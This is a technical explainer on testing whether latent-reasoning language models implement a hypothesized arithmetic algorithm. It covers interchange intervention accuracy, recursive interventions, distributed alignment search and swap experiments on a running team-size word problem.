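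In the team problem, if $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ range from 1 to 10, there are 1,000 inputs, a million base-source pairs for each variable, and a billion combinations for swapping both. Word problems also vary in wording, which multiplies the inputs further, so experimenters test a sample.

### From the exact requirement to a sampled score

For one variable $V$ and $n$ sampled pairs of a base $b_j$ and a source $s_j$, the interchange intervention accuracy is

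$$\mathrm{IIA}_V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf 1\Big[\,\mathcal N_{\Pi_V \leftarrow \Pi_V(s_j)}(b_j) = \mathcal H_{V \leftarrow V(s_j)}(b_j)\Big].$$

The left side of the equation in brackets is the network's answer on the base after the swap, and the right side is the counterfactual answer. The bracket equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ.

The sampled score estimates the share of successes among all the pairs one could have drawn. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, works out how precise such estimates are. If an experimenter fixes $n$ in advance and draws the pairs independently, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the error is at most

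$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

At 95% confidence, 1,000 pairs give a margin of error of 4.3 percentage points, and a margin of 1 point takes about 18,400 pairs. Scores near 100% allow tighter bounds, but not certainty. After 300 successes in 300 swaps, a failure rate of 1% is still compatible with the data at the 95% level, which would mean 10,000 failures among the million pairs for $S_1$.

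The formula no longer holds if the experimenter keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good. Asiaee gives bounds that remain valid under repeated checking. The simplest one widens the margin at 1,000 pairs from 4.3 to about 9.5 points, and a more refined one needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments.

The score also depends on which interventions go into the sample. Asiaee gives the example of a test that swaps each variable of a simplified model with probability $p$. The test measures agreement under mild changes at $p = 0.1$ and under much more severe ones at $p = 0.5$, so the two scores are evidence for different claims. For the team problem, suppose $S_1$ swaps succeed 90% of the time and $S_2$ swaps 50%. A combined score could be anywhere between these figures, depending on the mix of swaps, so it is better to report one score per variable.

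Another gap is that IIA compares only answers, which a larger sample does not change. The exact requirement also covers the intermediate variables, so after a swap of $S_1$, the state for $S_2$ must represent 20. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) makes this criticism in general terms, noting that the score leaves out the algorithm's variables, mechanisms and causal graph. *PLOT* (2026) likewise treats a high IIA as support for a correspondence on the evaluated pairs, not as proof of an exact or constructive abstraction.

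Some papers use a weaker definition. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines causal abstraction relative to a data set of input pairs, so an IIA of 1 on that data set is sufficient. Readers therefore need to check which definition a paper uses when it reports that an algorithm "abstracts" a network.

### Approximate abstraction

Trained networks rarely meet the exact requirement, so Geiger and colleagues also define a graded version. It uses a measure of similarity between the two results, a probability distribution over the interventions, and a statistic that summarizes the similarities in one number. If that number is above a cutoff $\eta$, the algorithm is an $\eta$-approximate abstraction of the network. IIA is the special case where the similarity is 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise, and the statistic is the average.

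Average numerical error is an alternative to IIA. If the counterfactual answer is 30, IIA counts 29 and 3 as equal failures, whereas numerical error treats 29 as nearly right. But numerical error can also make a swap that had no effect look partly successful, because the unchanged answer, 24, is only 6 away from 30. Another option is to use the worst case instead of the average, so that a single bad failure determines the result. This is closer to the exact requirement but probably too strict for most trained networks.

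The theory doesn't specify a value for $\eta$, and an average doesn't show where the failures are. An IIA of 80% could mean that one swap in five fails at random, or that every swap fails when $Z$ is 9 or 10. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the overall score as a preliminary signal in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. If the score is near-perfect, the hypothesis may be adequate, and if it is at chance, the alignment probably carries no information. Scores in between need further analysis.

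### Chance and the model's own accuracy

The chance level depends on the task. With random team problems whose numbers range from 1 to 10, a swap that has no effect still counts as a success on the 6.7% of pairs that share $S_1$, and a swap that makes the model print the source's answer counts as a success on the 10% that share $Z$. An IIA of 60% is far above both rates.

In the task with two pairs of shapes, 60% would mean almost nothing. If the three shapes are equally likely, a pair matches with probability 1/3. Two inputs then agree on whether their first pair matches with probability

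$$\left(\tfrac13\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac23\right)^2 = \tfrac59.$$

If swapping that variable has no effect, the swap therefore still scores about 56%. Keeping only pairs whose counterfactual answer differs from the base answer would lower this score to zero. But on a yes-or-no task, any disturbance that reliably flips the answer would then score 100%, so such a task also needs pairs whose two answers match.

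Calculations like these cover only the simplest ways to succeed by accident, so it is better to measure the rate of accidental success, as Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane did at a random position.

The model's ordinary accuracy also sets an upper limit. Geiger and colleagues point out that if the base and the source are always the same input, every swap puts back the state that was already there, and IIA becomes task accuracy. An error-free algorithm can therefore be an exact abstraction only if the model gets every problem right. The GPT-2 version of CODI solves fewer than half of the problems in GSM8K, so no error-free algorithm can be an exact abstraction of it on the whole dataset.

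Li, Tan and colleagues test only inputs that the model answers correctly, to separate failures of the interpretation from ordinary mistakes. This excluded few inputs, since their fine-tuned GPT-2 was right 99.7% of the time. But the restriction doesn't fully separate the two. After the swap from (4, 6, 3) into (3, 5, 2), the model has to compute 10 + 10 × 2, which appears in neither problem, and it may do this badly even if it solves both originals.

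For $S_1$, we can compare IIA with the model's accuracy on real problems, because some real problem always has the required values. In this example, that problem is (4, 6, 2), with $S_1 = 10$ and $Z = 2$. If the model solves 85% of these matching problems, an IIA of 83% is about as high as one could reasonably expect. This ceiling is rough, since the model could misread the real problem and still handle the swapped state correctly. For $S_2$, there is often no matching problem, as with 30 recruits for a team of 8.

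### What a perfect score for one variable leaves open

Even if $S_1$ passes all million possible swaps, the rival formula from earlier, $A = S_1 \times W$ with $W = 1 + Z$, fits exactly as well as the hypothesized algorithm. If we remove $S_2$ from the hypothesized algorithm and $W$ from the rival, both compute the answer from $S_1$ and the inputs by the same function. A test of $S_1$ supports this smaller algorithm but gives no information about how the network gets from $S_1$ to the answer.

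Swapping $S_2$ does distinguish the hypothesized algorithm from the rival, since it alone predicts 38 with the source (4, 6, 3). The rival predicts 32 for a swap of $W$, but getting 32 would be weaker evidence for the rival. Swapping a state that carries only the recruiting rate $Z$ would also give 32, because 8 + 8 × 3 = 32, and the hypothesized algorithm needs $Z$ too.

A positive result on the $S_2$ test is more informative than a negative one. If swapping the state at some latent step reliably gives 38, that is good evidence that the network has a separate $S_2$ there. If no step does this, the rival gains some support, but the experimenter may have missed the right site, or the network may spread $S_2$ over several states.

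### Testing the link between the steps

Even good scores for both variables do not fully test the exact requirement. The hypothesized algorithm computes $S_2$ *from* $S_1$. Swapping $S_1$ shows that a new team size affects the answer, and swapping $S_2$ shows that the model adds whatever number $e_5$ holds. But $S_1$ might affect the answer without going through $e_5$, for example through a second copy of $S_2$ in $e_6$. If the scores are well below 100%, the swaps of $S_1$ and $S_2$ may also succeed on different problems.

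A recursive interchange intervention, which inserts a state from a run that already contains a swap, tests the link directly. It needs three problems here:

1. Run (4, 6, 3) and store $e_3$, which should hold $S_1 = 10$.
2. Run (3, 5, 2) with this $e_3$, let the model recompute the later steps, and store the new $e_5$. It should hold 10 × 2 = 20.
3. Run (5, 1, 4) with this $e_5$ and let the model answer.

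Without a swap, the third problem has $S_1 = 6$, $S_2 = 24$ and an answer of 30. If a swap changes $S_2$ to 20, the hypothesized algorithm predicts 26.

| What $e_5$ brings into the third run | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| $S_2$ after it responded to the new $S_1$ | 6 + 20 | 26 |
| $S_2$ as it was in the unaltered (3, 5, 2) | 6 + 16 | 22 |
| $S_2$ of (4, 6, 3), carried along by $e_3$ | 6 + 30 | 36 |
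| Nothing that affects the answer | 6 + 24 | 30 |
| $S_1$ and $S_2$ together | 10 + 20 | 30 |

None of the three problems has an $S_2$ of 20. The model gets 20 only by multiplying the team size from the first problem by the recruiting rate from the second. The third prompt contains neither number, so the model can't compute 20 from it. An answer of 26 is therefore hard to explain unless $e_5$ holds a number that the model computed from the swapped $S_1$.

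The last two rows of the table both give 30. An experimenter who needs to tell them apart can use (5, 1, 2) as the third problem. Its own answer is 18, and the other predictions stay the same.

Two simpler swaps help interpret a failure. Moving $e_5$ from an unaltered run of (3, 5, 2) into (5, 1, 4) should give 22. If it doesn't, $e_5$ probably isn't a usable $S_2$ site, and the recursive test can't be used to assess the link. Moving $e_5$ from the real problem (4, 6, 2), where $S_2$ is 20 without any intervention, should give 26. If this swap works but the recursive one doesn't, the problem is how $e_5$ responds to the altered $e_3$.

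Recursive scores will usually be lower than ordinary ones because two swaps have to succeed. If each swap works 80% of the time and the failures are independent, 64% of chains succeed, even if the link matches the algorithm exactly.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) note in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that the interventions allowed under constructive abstraction always include recursive ones. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measured with ordinary swaps leaves these out, so it covers only part of what constructive abstraction requires.

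### Several algorithms can fit one network

More than one algorithm can get perfect scores for every intermediate variable on the same network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. They trained networks with two small hidden layers on logical functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Many combinations of simpler logic gates compute XOR, and they listed 56 formulas up to a fixed depth. To test each formula, they assigned its intermediate gates to groups of neurons in different ways and measured IIA for each assignment.

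In their first example, a network with three neurons per hidden layer, they tested two formulas by hand. Both reached an IIA of 1, and together they had 159 perfect mappings, not counting those that a broader mapping already covered. In another network of the same size, they tested all 56 formulas, and four fitted.

Among networks with at least one perfect mapping, the median number of such mappings rose from 8 with two neurons per hidden layer to 3,700 with five. Fewer than 2% of all trained networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions.

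Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction. They first looked for parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, then interpreted the neurons in those parts. The network from the first example had 85 such parts, with 45,543 interpretations in total. This procedure doesn't use IIA, but it led to the same kind of ambiguity.

In these counts, Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they use different algorithms or if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. A difference in algorithm is a serious problem for someone who wants to know whether a latent reasoning model computes $S_1$ and then $S_2$, but a difference in neurons may just mean that the network stores a value in more than one place.

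Logic gates may also make accidental fits unusually easy, since each intermediate variable has only two values. In the team problem with numbers up to 10, $S_1$ has 19 possible values, and a wrong hypothesis would have to predict many different answers correctly. Fewer algorithms might therefore pass there, though the two formulas for the team's final size show that some ambiguity remains. Méloux and colleagues grant that their networks are very different from language models, but they argue that anyone who thinks the ambiguity disappears in larger networks should have to show why.

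They also discuss when this matters. Several explanations can serve equally well for predicting and controlling the network's answers, but in their view current criteria are insufficient for finding out which algorithm the network uses. One remedy they suggest is to move IIA closer to full causal abstraction by requiring a causal justification for every component that an explanation leaves out.

### Stricter and looser views of "implemented"

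Whether a network implements an algorithm also depends on how freely one may redescribe its states. On the strictest view, each variable needs its own set of neurons. This excludes many trained networks, because they spread information over overlapping sets. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a network trained on the task with two pairs of shapes. Researchers found no separate set of neurons for each variable, but they did find the expected algorithm after rotating a hidden layer's activation space.

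Under causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some *translation* of the network, where a translation is a redescription that loses no information. The definition is stricter when fewer translations are permitted. Most work on language models permits only linear translations, such as rotations, which the experimenter can learn from data. If every translation is permitted, then under mild conditions every network implements every algorithm that solves its task.

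The team problem shows why the loosest view is controversial. Suppose a network computes the final answer $A$ directly from the prompt and stores it at one site. It also stores $S_1$ at another site but never uses that value. Swapping $S_1$ leaves the answer at 24, so the network fails the ordinary test. But we can redescribe the two stored numbers, $S_1$ and $A$, as $S_1$ and $A - S_1$, which equals $S_2$. Setting $S_2$ to 30 then means changing the stored answer to 38. Setting $S_1$ to 10 means changing the stored $S_1$ and also rewriting how the network computes the stored answer, so that the answer becomes 30. With these more elaborate interventions, the network matches the hypothesized algorithm.

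Geiger, Harding and Icard consider a logical circuit with the same structure and are inclined to say that it does implement the algorithm, because the translation gives full control over the system in the algorithm's terms. They acknowledge the strong intuition that such a system doesn't really use the algorithm, but they think this intuition is about good explanations. On their account, an implementation claim can be true even if it explains very little.

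They want an explanation to help predict behavior on new inputs. If a latent reasoning model really has a state for $S_1$, an alignment found on team problems should also work on a problem about a library that buys more books and then adds two further copies of each. An alignment that depends on a contrived translation is unlikely to carry over. This standard seems sensible for latent reasoning, where most of the interest is in problems nobody has tested yet.

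A stricter test could also require that the state *represents* the variable. Geiger, Harding and Icard use three conditions: the state carries information about the variable, the system uses that information for the task, and the state can be wrong. Decoding 8 from $e_3$ is evidence for the first condition, and a successful swap is evidence for the second. The model's mistakes can provide evidence for the third. Suppose the model answers 27 to the original team problem, and the alignment assigns 9 to $e_3$ instead of 8. Since 9 × 3 is 27, the wrong state would explain the wrong answer.

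Such mistakes raise a difficulty for the exact requirement. An algorithm that adds 3 and 5 to get 9 in just this case would match the network better than the correct algorithm does, so strictly speaking, the network implements that one. But the correct algorithm is simpler and lets us call the 9 an error, so Geiger, Harding and Icard consider the possibility that it explains more, even though it fits less well. On that view, an IIA somewhat below 100% doesn't by itself count against the hypothesized algorithm, as long as the algorithm's variables also account for the failures.

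## Finding the variable inside the state with distributed alignment search

A latent state in the smallest GPT-2 has 768 coordinates, and neither Coconut nor CODI trains the model to reserve a state for a single quantity. Suppose the third latent state holds both the team size $S_1$ and the recruiting rate $Z$. Swapping the whole state from (4, 6, 3) into (3, 5, 2) then replaces both numbers, and the model answers 10 × (1 + 3) = 40 instead of the predicted 10 × (1 + 2) = 30. The swap can therefore fail even if the model follows the hypothesized algorithm exactly.

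One fix is to swap only the part of the state that carries $S_1$, which doesn't have to be a subset of the 768 coordinates.

### Two numbers in two coordinates

A state with just two coordinates is enough to show the problem. Let $a$ be the team size and $b$ the recruiting rate, and suppose the network stores them as

$$h = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\,(a+b,\; a-b).$$

The rest of the network recovers $a$ and $b$ from $h$ and computes $ab + a$, the team's final size. The base has $a = 8$ and $b = 2$, so its state is $(10, 6)/\sqrt2$. The source has $a = 10$ and $b = 3$, so its state is $(13, 7)/\sqrt2$.

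If the experimenter swaps only the first coordinate, the state becomes $(13, 6)/\sqrt2$. The network recovers $a = 9.5$ and $b = 3.5$ from it and outputs 42.75, which matches no prediction. Swapping only the second coordinate fails too, because each coordinate mixes $a$ and $b$.

The matrix

$$R = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix}$$

undoes the mixing, since $Rh = (a, b)$. The experimenter can multiply both states by $R$, swap the first of the new coordinates, and multiply by the inverse of $R$ to get back to a state the network can use. That state is $(12, 8)/\sqrt2$, and the answer is 30.

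| What the experimenter swaps | $a$ | $b$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 2 | 24 |
| The whole state | 10 | 3 | 40 |
| The first raw coordinate | 9.5 | 3.5 | 42.75 |
| The second raw coordinate | 8.5 | 1.5 | 21.25 |
| The rotated coordinate $a$ | 10 | 2 | 30 |

$R$ is an orthogonal matrix, so it preserves lengths and angles. (This one also flips an axis, but the literature calls all such matrices rotations.) The experimenter has therefore changed only the axes used to describe the network's state between the last three rows, not the network itself.

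### How the search works

We know $R$ in the example because we built the network. For a trained model, where $R$ is unknown, distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it from data. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. Earlier work tested groups of neurons one at a time, which takes too long in a large network and can't find a variable that shares its neurons with another variable.

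To swap one variable, DAS needs only the $k$ rotated axes that carry it. Let $P$ be a matrix whose $k$ columns are these axes, at right angles to each other and of length 1. The new state is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + PP^{\top}(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

$P^{\top}$ measures how much the two states differ along each of the $k$ axes, and $P$ turns these differences back into a vector in the original coordinates. Everything at right angles to the $k$ axes keeps its base value. In the two-number example, $P$ is the single column $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$. The two states differ by $(3, 1)/\sqrt2$, and $P^{\top}$ turns this into 2, the difference between a team of 10 and a team of 8.

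DAS adjusts $P$ until such swaps produce the counterfactual answers. It can't maximize IIA directly, because IIA only counts successes and so gives no hint about how to improve a near miss. It instead minimizes the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the counterfactual answer. In pseudocode, with `H` again standing for the hypothesized algorithm:

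```
P = random matrix with k orthonormal columns
for each training pair (base, source):
    h_base   = the model's state at the site on base
    h_source = the model's state at the site on source
    h_new    = h_base + P Pᵀ (h_source - h_base)
    target   = H(base, S1 = S1(source))
    loss     = -log probability of target when the model
               continues the base run from h_new
    update P to reduce the loss, keeping its columns orthonormal
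choose k, the site and the random seed on separate tuning pairs
report IIA on test pairs that played no part in any of this
```

Because the model's weights stay frozen, training $P$ can't teach the model to solve team problems. It can still find directions that happen to push the answer the right way on the training pairs, so the score on held-out pairs is what counts.

One pair is not nearly enough to determine $P$. In the two-number example, a direction about 96° away from the correct one also gives 30, by changing $a$ to about 7.9 and $b$ to about 2.8. With the source (4, 6, 4), where $a = 10$ and $b = 4$, the correct direction still gives 30 but the wrong one gives about 37. More pairs rule out more wrong directions, as long as $S_1$ and $Z$ vary independently across the pairs.

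Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a small network on the earlier task with two pairs of shapes, replacing the shapes with arbitrary objects, and used DAS to look for the two intermediate variables. DAS reached an IIA of 100% in the first hidden layer, while the best alignment with unrotated groups of neurons reached 73%. These scores come from the training pairs, so they are weaker evidence of generalization than held-out scores would be, but a 27-point gap in a layer 16 neurons wide is hard to explain by overfitting alone.

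Geiger, Wu and colleagues also found a way to test what a DAS subspace holds. In a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence follows from another, DAS found a subspace that appeared to hold the relation between two words, such as that "dog" entails "mammal". They then trained another rotation within that subspace to swap the identity of only one of the words. The swap succeeded on up to 98% of pairs, so the subspace was storing the two words, and the network computed their relation later. In the network for pairs of objects, the same test stayed at chance, so that subspace did seem to hold the relation.

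This shows whether a state in the team problem holds the sum 8 or the addends 3 and 5, which whole-state swaps left unresolved. With the source (7, 3, 4), moving the sum gives 10 × 3 = 30. Moving only the first addend gives a team of 7 + 5 = 12 and an answer of 36, while moving only the second gives a team of 3 + 3 = 6 and an answer of 18. If some smaller part of the $S_1$ subspace reliably produces 36 or 18, the state holds the addends, and the model hasn't yet added them at that step.

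### Learning the size of the subspace

The experimenter has to choose $k$ before running DAS. If $k$ is too small, the swap transfers only part of $S_1$, and if it is too large, the swap may also transfer $Z$. Trying every value of $k$ would take up to 768 training runs for each site.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, replaced this search with a boundary that DAS learns together with the rotation. Their method, Boundless DAS, learns a full rotation $R$ and gives each rotated coordinate $i$ a weight between 0 and 1. For a single variable that starts at the first coordinate, the weight is roughly

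$$m_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{c - i}{\beta}\right),$$

where $c$ is the learned boundary and $\beta$ controls how sharp it is. The new state takes a share $m_i$ of coordinate $i$ from the source and the rest from the base. Early in training $\beta$ is large, so coordinates on both sides of the boundary contribute a little and the gradient can move $c$ in either direction. With $c = 20$ and $\beta = 2$, for example, coordinate 18 has a weight of 0.73 and coordinate 22 a weight of 0.27. As $\beta$ shrinks, these weights approach 1 and 0. For the final evaluation, every weight becomes exactly 0 or 1, and the swap is an ordinary DAS swap again.

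Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, which had to say whether a price lies between two bounds and was right in 85% of cases. They compared four algorithms that all solve the task. IIA peaked at 90% for an algorithm that checks the price against the lower bound and stores the result, and at 86% for one that stores a separate check for each bound. For the other two, one of which measures the distance from the midpoint of the range, it peaked at 70% and 72%, not far above the roughly 60% that a random rotation scored. Where DAS found a variable, 5 to 10% of the state's dimensions were enough to hold it.

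Boundless DAS doesn't always find such small subspaces. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) used it on a task where a model has to complete a sentence with the right name. The subspace for the position of a name took up about 15% of the dimensions, and the one for the name itself took up 47%. The larger one outperformed an ordinary DAS subspace with 20 dimensions, so the extra dimensions did help. But a subspace that fills nearly half the state doesn't locate the variable precisely, and it has room for many other quantities.

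### Two results to compare against

Two studies from 2026 report DAS scores on arithmetic for ordinary language models without latent steps, and their results are almost opposite.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for the carry in column-by-column addition. Dalton trained Boundless DAS on pairs of four-digit problems in which swapping the carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. For example, no carry enters the tens column in 1234 + 2513 = 3747, but if one did, the answer would be 3757. A swap counted as successful only if the model produced the entire predicted answer.

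Dalton tested two checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, one from after supervised fine-tuning and one from the end of training. He used 1,024 pairs to learn the subspaces and 256 for tuning, tried four layers and two positions, and evaluated the best combination on 64 held-out pairs. The swap succeeded on 1 pair (1.6%) for the earlier checkpoint and 8 pairs (12.5%) for the final one. With so few pairs, the final checkpoint's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 23%. The learned subspaces filled just over half of the 4,096 dimensions, so the swaps didn't fail for lack of dimensions.

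Linear probes had predicted the incoming carry from the last token of the prompt with 71 to 74% accuracy, against 57% for always guessing the more common value. The carry was somewhat decodable, but swapping the learned subspace rarely controlled it. Dalton does not conclude that the models have no carry variable. They may spread it over several positions, encode it non-linearly, or not use this algorithm, and the search may have covered the wrong sites. The models may also have recomputed the carry after the swap, since the digits were still in the context. A cruder intervention, replacing the full activations of eight tokens at a later layer, never produced the complete predicted answer on 64 controlled pairs.

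Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, had much more success with Gemma4-12B-it. The model added and subtracted numbers up to 99, given as text or as a picture, and the researchers trained DAS separately for each of the four combinations of operation and format. They swapped 22 of the state's 3,840 dimensions at a late layer, just before the model started to print its answer. The model then printed the source's complete number in 69 to 86% of cases, depending on the combination. In a second model, Ministral-3-14B, the range was only 30 to 40%.

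Juan and colleagues then split the 22 dimensions into 9 that directly affect which digit the model prints next and 13 that don't. Suppose the base answer is 31 and two source problems have the answers 52 and 57, which share their first digit. Over many triplets of this kind, when all 22 dimensions came from the 52 problem, the model printed 52 with a mean IIA of 0.799. When the 9 came from the 52 problem and the 13 from the 57 problem, it printed 57 with an IIA of 0.692. As a control, they took the 13 from a problem with an unrelated answer instead, and the model printed 57 only 8.9% of the time.

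So the 13 dimensions hold a specific second digit that the model won't print until its next step. This is encouraging for latent reasoning, where a state would also have to hold a number for later use. (The 8.9% is the control for the 0.692, not for the 0.799.)

The number in Gemma, however, was the final answer, and the site was the last position before the model printed it, so little computation remained that could undo the swap. $S_1$ is more like the carry, an intermediate quantity that the model still had to add to something. Multiplication may make $S_1$ even harder to control. When Juan and colleagues tried DAS on products and their intermediate values, they found weaker control spread over more layers, and they left multiplication out of their main comparison. A score of 80% would therefore be a very good result for $S_1$ in a latent chain, and a score near zero would not show that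 $S_1$ is absent.

### Setting up DAS for a latent chain

A limited literature search in October 2026 found no published run of DAS on the latent states of Coconut or CODI. There is no obvious technical obstacle. Official CODI checkpoints are available, and Li and colleagues used them for their GPT-2 and Llama models. A full rotation for GPT-2 has 768 × 768, or about 590,000, entries, and a subspace with $k = 16$ needs only 12,288, compared with 16.8 million for the rotation in the Alpaca experiment.

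In a latent chain, $h_{\text{base}}$ and $h_{\text{source}}$ are the fed-back vectors $e_t$ from the two runs. After a swap at step 3, the model recomputes $e_4$, $e_5$ and $e_6$ and then answers, so the gradient must flow back from the answer through three latent passes to reach $P$. If the answer has more than one token, the loss sums a term for each token, computed with the correct earlier tokens as input. During evaluation, the model should generate the whole answer without being given those tokens, as Juan and colleagues did.

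The experimenter could learn a separate subspace for each of the six steps or one subspace for all of them. Separate subspaces are the better starting point, because the model may store $S_1$ in different directions at different steps, or only at some steps. A shared subspace tests the stronger claim that the model uses the same directions for the team size wherever it stores it. This seems possible because every latent state enters the same network at the same place, but training doesn't require it.

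If a shared subspace does badly, the steps may still use closely related formats. Juan and colleagues found this with text and images. A subspace learned on one modality recovered on average only 53.2% of the effect when applied to the same operation in the other. They then fitted a rotation and a single scaling factor to turn differences between states in one modality into differences in the other. This raised the recovery to 91.4%, whereas a random rotation recovered almost nothing. For steps 3 and 4 of a latent chain, one could similarly learn a subspace at each step, fit a rotation between them, and check on held-out problems whether the change from 8 to 10 at step 3, once rotated, also works at step 4.

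### Two variables at the same step

The fifth latent state might hold both $S_1$ and $S_2$ for the final addition. DAS can look for both at once by learning two orthogonal subspaces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) states the general hypothesis behind this, which is that a suitable transformation splits the state into one subspace for each variable and a leftover subspace that has no effect on behaviour.

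If $e_5$ already contains $S_2$, the multiplication is over, so with the source (4, 6, 4) the correct target for the $S_1$ part is 26, as in a frozen swap, not 30. Training towards 30 at this step means searching for directions that turn 16 into 20, but the source state contains 40, not 20. Since nobody knows in advance when the model multiplies, it makes sense to train one subspace towards 26 and another towards 30 at each step and compare them on held-out pairs. The first step at which the subspace trained towards 26 does better would estimate when the model has used $S_1$ in the multiplication.

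Swapping only the $S_2$ part should give 8 + 40 = 48, and swapping both parts should give 50. The combined swap is worth testing because two subspaces can each give the predicted answer when swapped alone but interfere when swapped together.

Even then, successful searches for two different variables may have found much the same directions. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) examines how models choose between "he", "she" and "they" for a person in a short text. The study used Boundless DAS to look for three mechanisms, based on: the pronoun that the text gave this person, the stereotype for the person's occupation, and the most recent pronoun of any kind. DAS found a subspace for each. The researchers then froze the three rotations and tested each one on data sets designed to isolate the other mechanisms. In a Gemma model with 9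 billion parameters, the rotation for the most recent pronoun scored 99% on its own data set and 12% and 0% on the other two. But the rotations for the given pronoun and the stereotype tended to succeed and fail together across models, and Trinley and colleagues conclude that these two behave as one overlapping subspace.

For the team problem, the equivalent check is to swap the $S_1$ subspace and count how often the model answers 48, then swap the $S_2$ subspace and count how often it answers 26. Both counts should be low.

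The requirement that the subspaces be at right angles can also cause failures. Suppose a two-number state stores the team size along $(1, 0)$ and the recruiting rate along $(0.6, 0.8)$, which is not perpendicular to it. A base input with a team of 8 and a rate of 2 has the state (9.2, 1.6), and a source input with a team of 10 and a rate of 3 has (11.8, 2.4). To change the team size without changing the recruiting rate, the swap has to move the base state along $(1, 0)$. That gives (11.8, 1.6), from which the network recovers a team of 10.6 instead of 10 and answers 31.8 instead of 30. No single direction gives the right answer for every pair, so a one-dimensional DAS swap can't exchange one of the numbers perfectly, even though the two are separable and the network computes the final size from them. Transformations other than rotations could fix this, though more flexible ones also make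 it easier to fit algorithms that the network doesn't use.

### Held-out problems, transfer and baselines

It is better to split the problems first and then form base-source pairs within each group, as Juan and colleagues did, because a random split of pairs can put the same problem in both training and test pairs. For the 1,000 team problems with numbers up to 10, a 70/15/15 split gives up to 490,000 pairs for training and 22,500 each for tuning and testing. The experimenter can also keep some team sizes out of training altogether. If swaps to a team of 13 work even though DAS never trained on that size, $P$ probably captures something about team size in general rather than a collection of separate cases.

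A harder test is to keep $P$ fixed and change the problems, for example by switching from teams to the library problem mentioned earlier, or to numbers from 11 to 20. The model may be worse at the new problems, so the comparison has to include its accuracy on them.

Wu and colleagues did this with Alpaca. They learned the subspace for the lower-bound check on a price range of \$5.49 to \$8.49 and tested it on \$2.51 to \$5.51. The best IIA was 94% on the first range and 95% on the second, about equal to Alpaca's accuracy on each. Adding irrelevant text before the instruction, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no", lowered IIA by only a few points.

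The scores also need baselines. The simplest is a random subspace of the same size, but this is a weak baseline when the state is large. Sixteen random directions out of 768 capture on average about 2% of the squared difference between two states, so swapping them will usually leave the answer at 24. Juan and colleagues made the comparison fairer by drawing their random subspaces from the directions in which the model's states vary most.

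The comparison should also include the whole-state swap, because it needs no training. If it gives 30 as often as DAS does, little in the state besides $S_1$ affects the answer, and the learned subspace adds little. If it mostly gives 40 while DAS gives 30, DAS has separated $S_1$ from the rest of the state, as intended. If it mostly leaves the answer at 24 while DAS gives 30, the DAS result is suspect, because the learned directions may be affecting the answer in a way that the model's own states never do.

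One can also run DAS at a position where it should fail. Wu and colleagues ran it on the token just before the price, which can't contain information about the price. For a latent chain, a word before the first number in the question would serve the same purpose.

They also ran Boundless DAS on a network of the same design with random weights, which solved almost none of the price problems. IIA still reached 69% at some positions. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 66%, so the search had mostly found directions that push the output towards "yes" or "no" regardless of the price. This network's score fell to 0% on every transfer test.

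## Swap experiments on arithmetic word problems

Most swap experiments on latent arithmetic replace whole states rather than a learned subspace. The team problem is from the experiment that came closest to testing the hypothesized algorithm on this kind of problem. The researchers trained a CODI model on top of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, with six latent steps, and wrote 20 templates for word problems that take three calculations. They filled the templates with numbers from 1 to 10 to get 1,000 prompts, each with two intermediate results and an answer. The work was a short sprint, and they call the results preliminary.

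### How much the latent steps contribute

A swap can change the answer only if the model uses its latent states, so it helps to know how much those states contribute. Shen and colleagues compared CODI with a separate model trained only on questions and answers. This comparison could overstate the contribution of the latent states, because CODI was also trained on written solutions, which may have improved its arithmetic whether or not it produces latent states.

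The Llama researchers removed this advantage by training one network to work in three modes. Special marker tokens select whether it answers at once, writes out its reasoning first, or produces latent states first. The modes share all their weights, so any gap between direct and latent answers has to come from the latent phase. The researchers trained the network on GSM8K and on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. They also tested it on MultiArith and SVAMP, two other collections of maths word problems.

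| Mode | GSM8K | MultiArith | SVAMP | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 36.72% | 67.78% | 45.77% | 67.19% |
| Written reasoning | 42.10% | 80.37% | 48.50% | 64.78% |
| Latent reasoning | 41.60% | 83.33% | 48.50% | 66.94% |

The latent phase adds almost 16 points on MultiArith but only about 5 on GSM8K, where the direct mode already reaches 88% of the latent mode's accuracy. For most GSM8K problems that the latent mode solves, then, the model could probably have found the answer without any latent states, and a swap has little to work on. The gap doesn't seem to grow with scale either. A Hugging Face user, cds-jb, in *CODI-Qwen3-8B (answer-only)*, repeated the training on a model with 8 billion parameters and measured 49.3% in latent mode and 45.9% in direct mode on GSM8K. (This is an unreviewed model page, but it documents its tests in some detail.)

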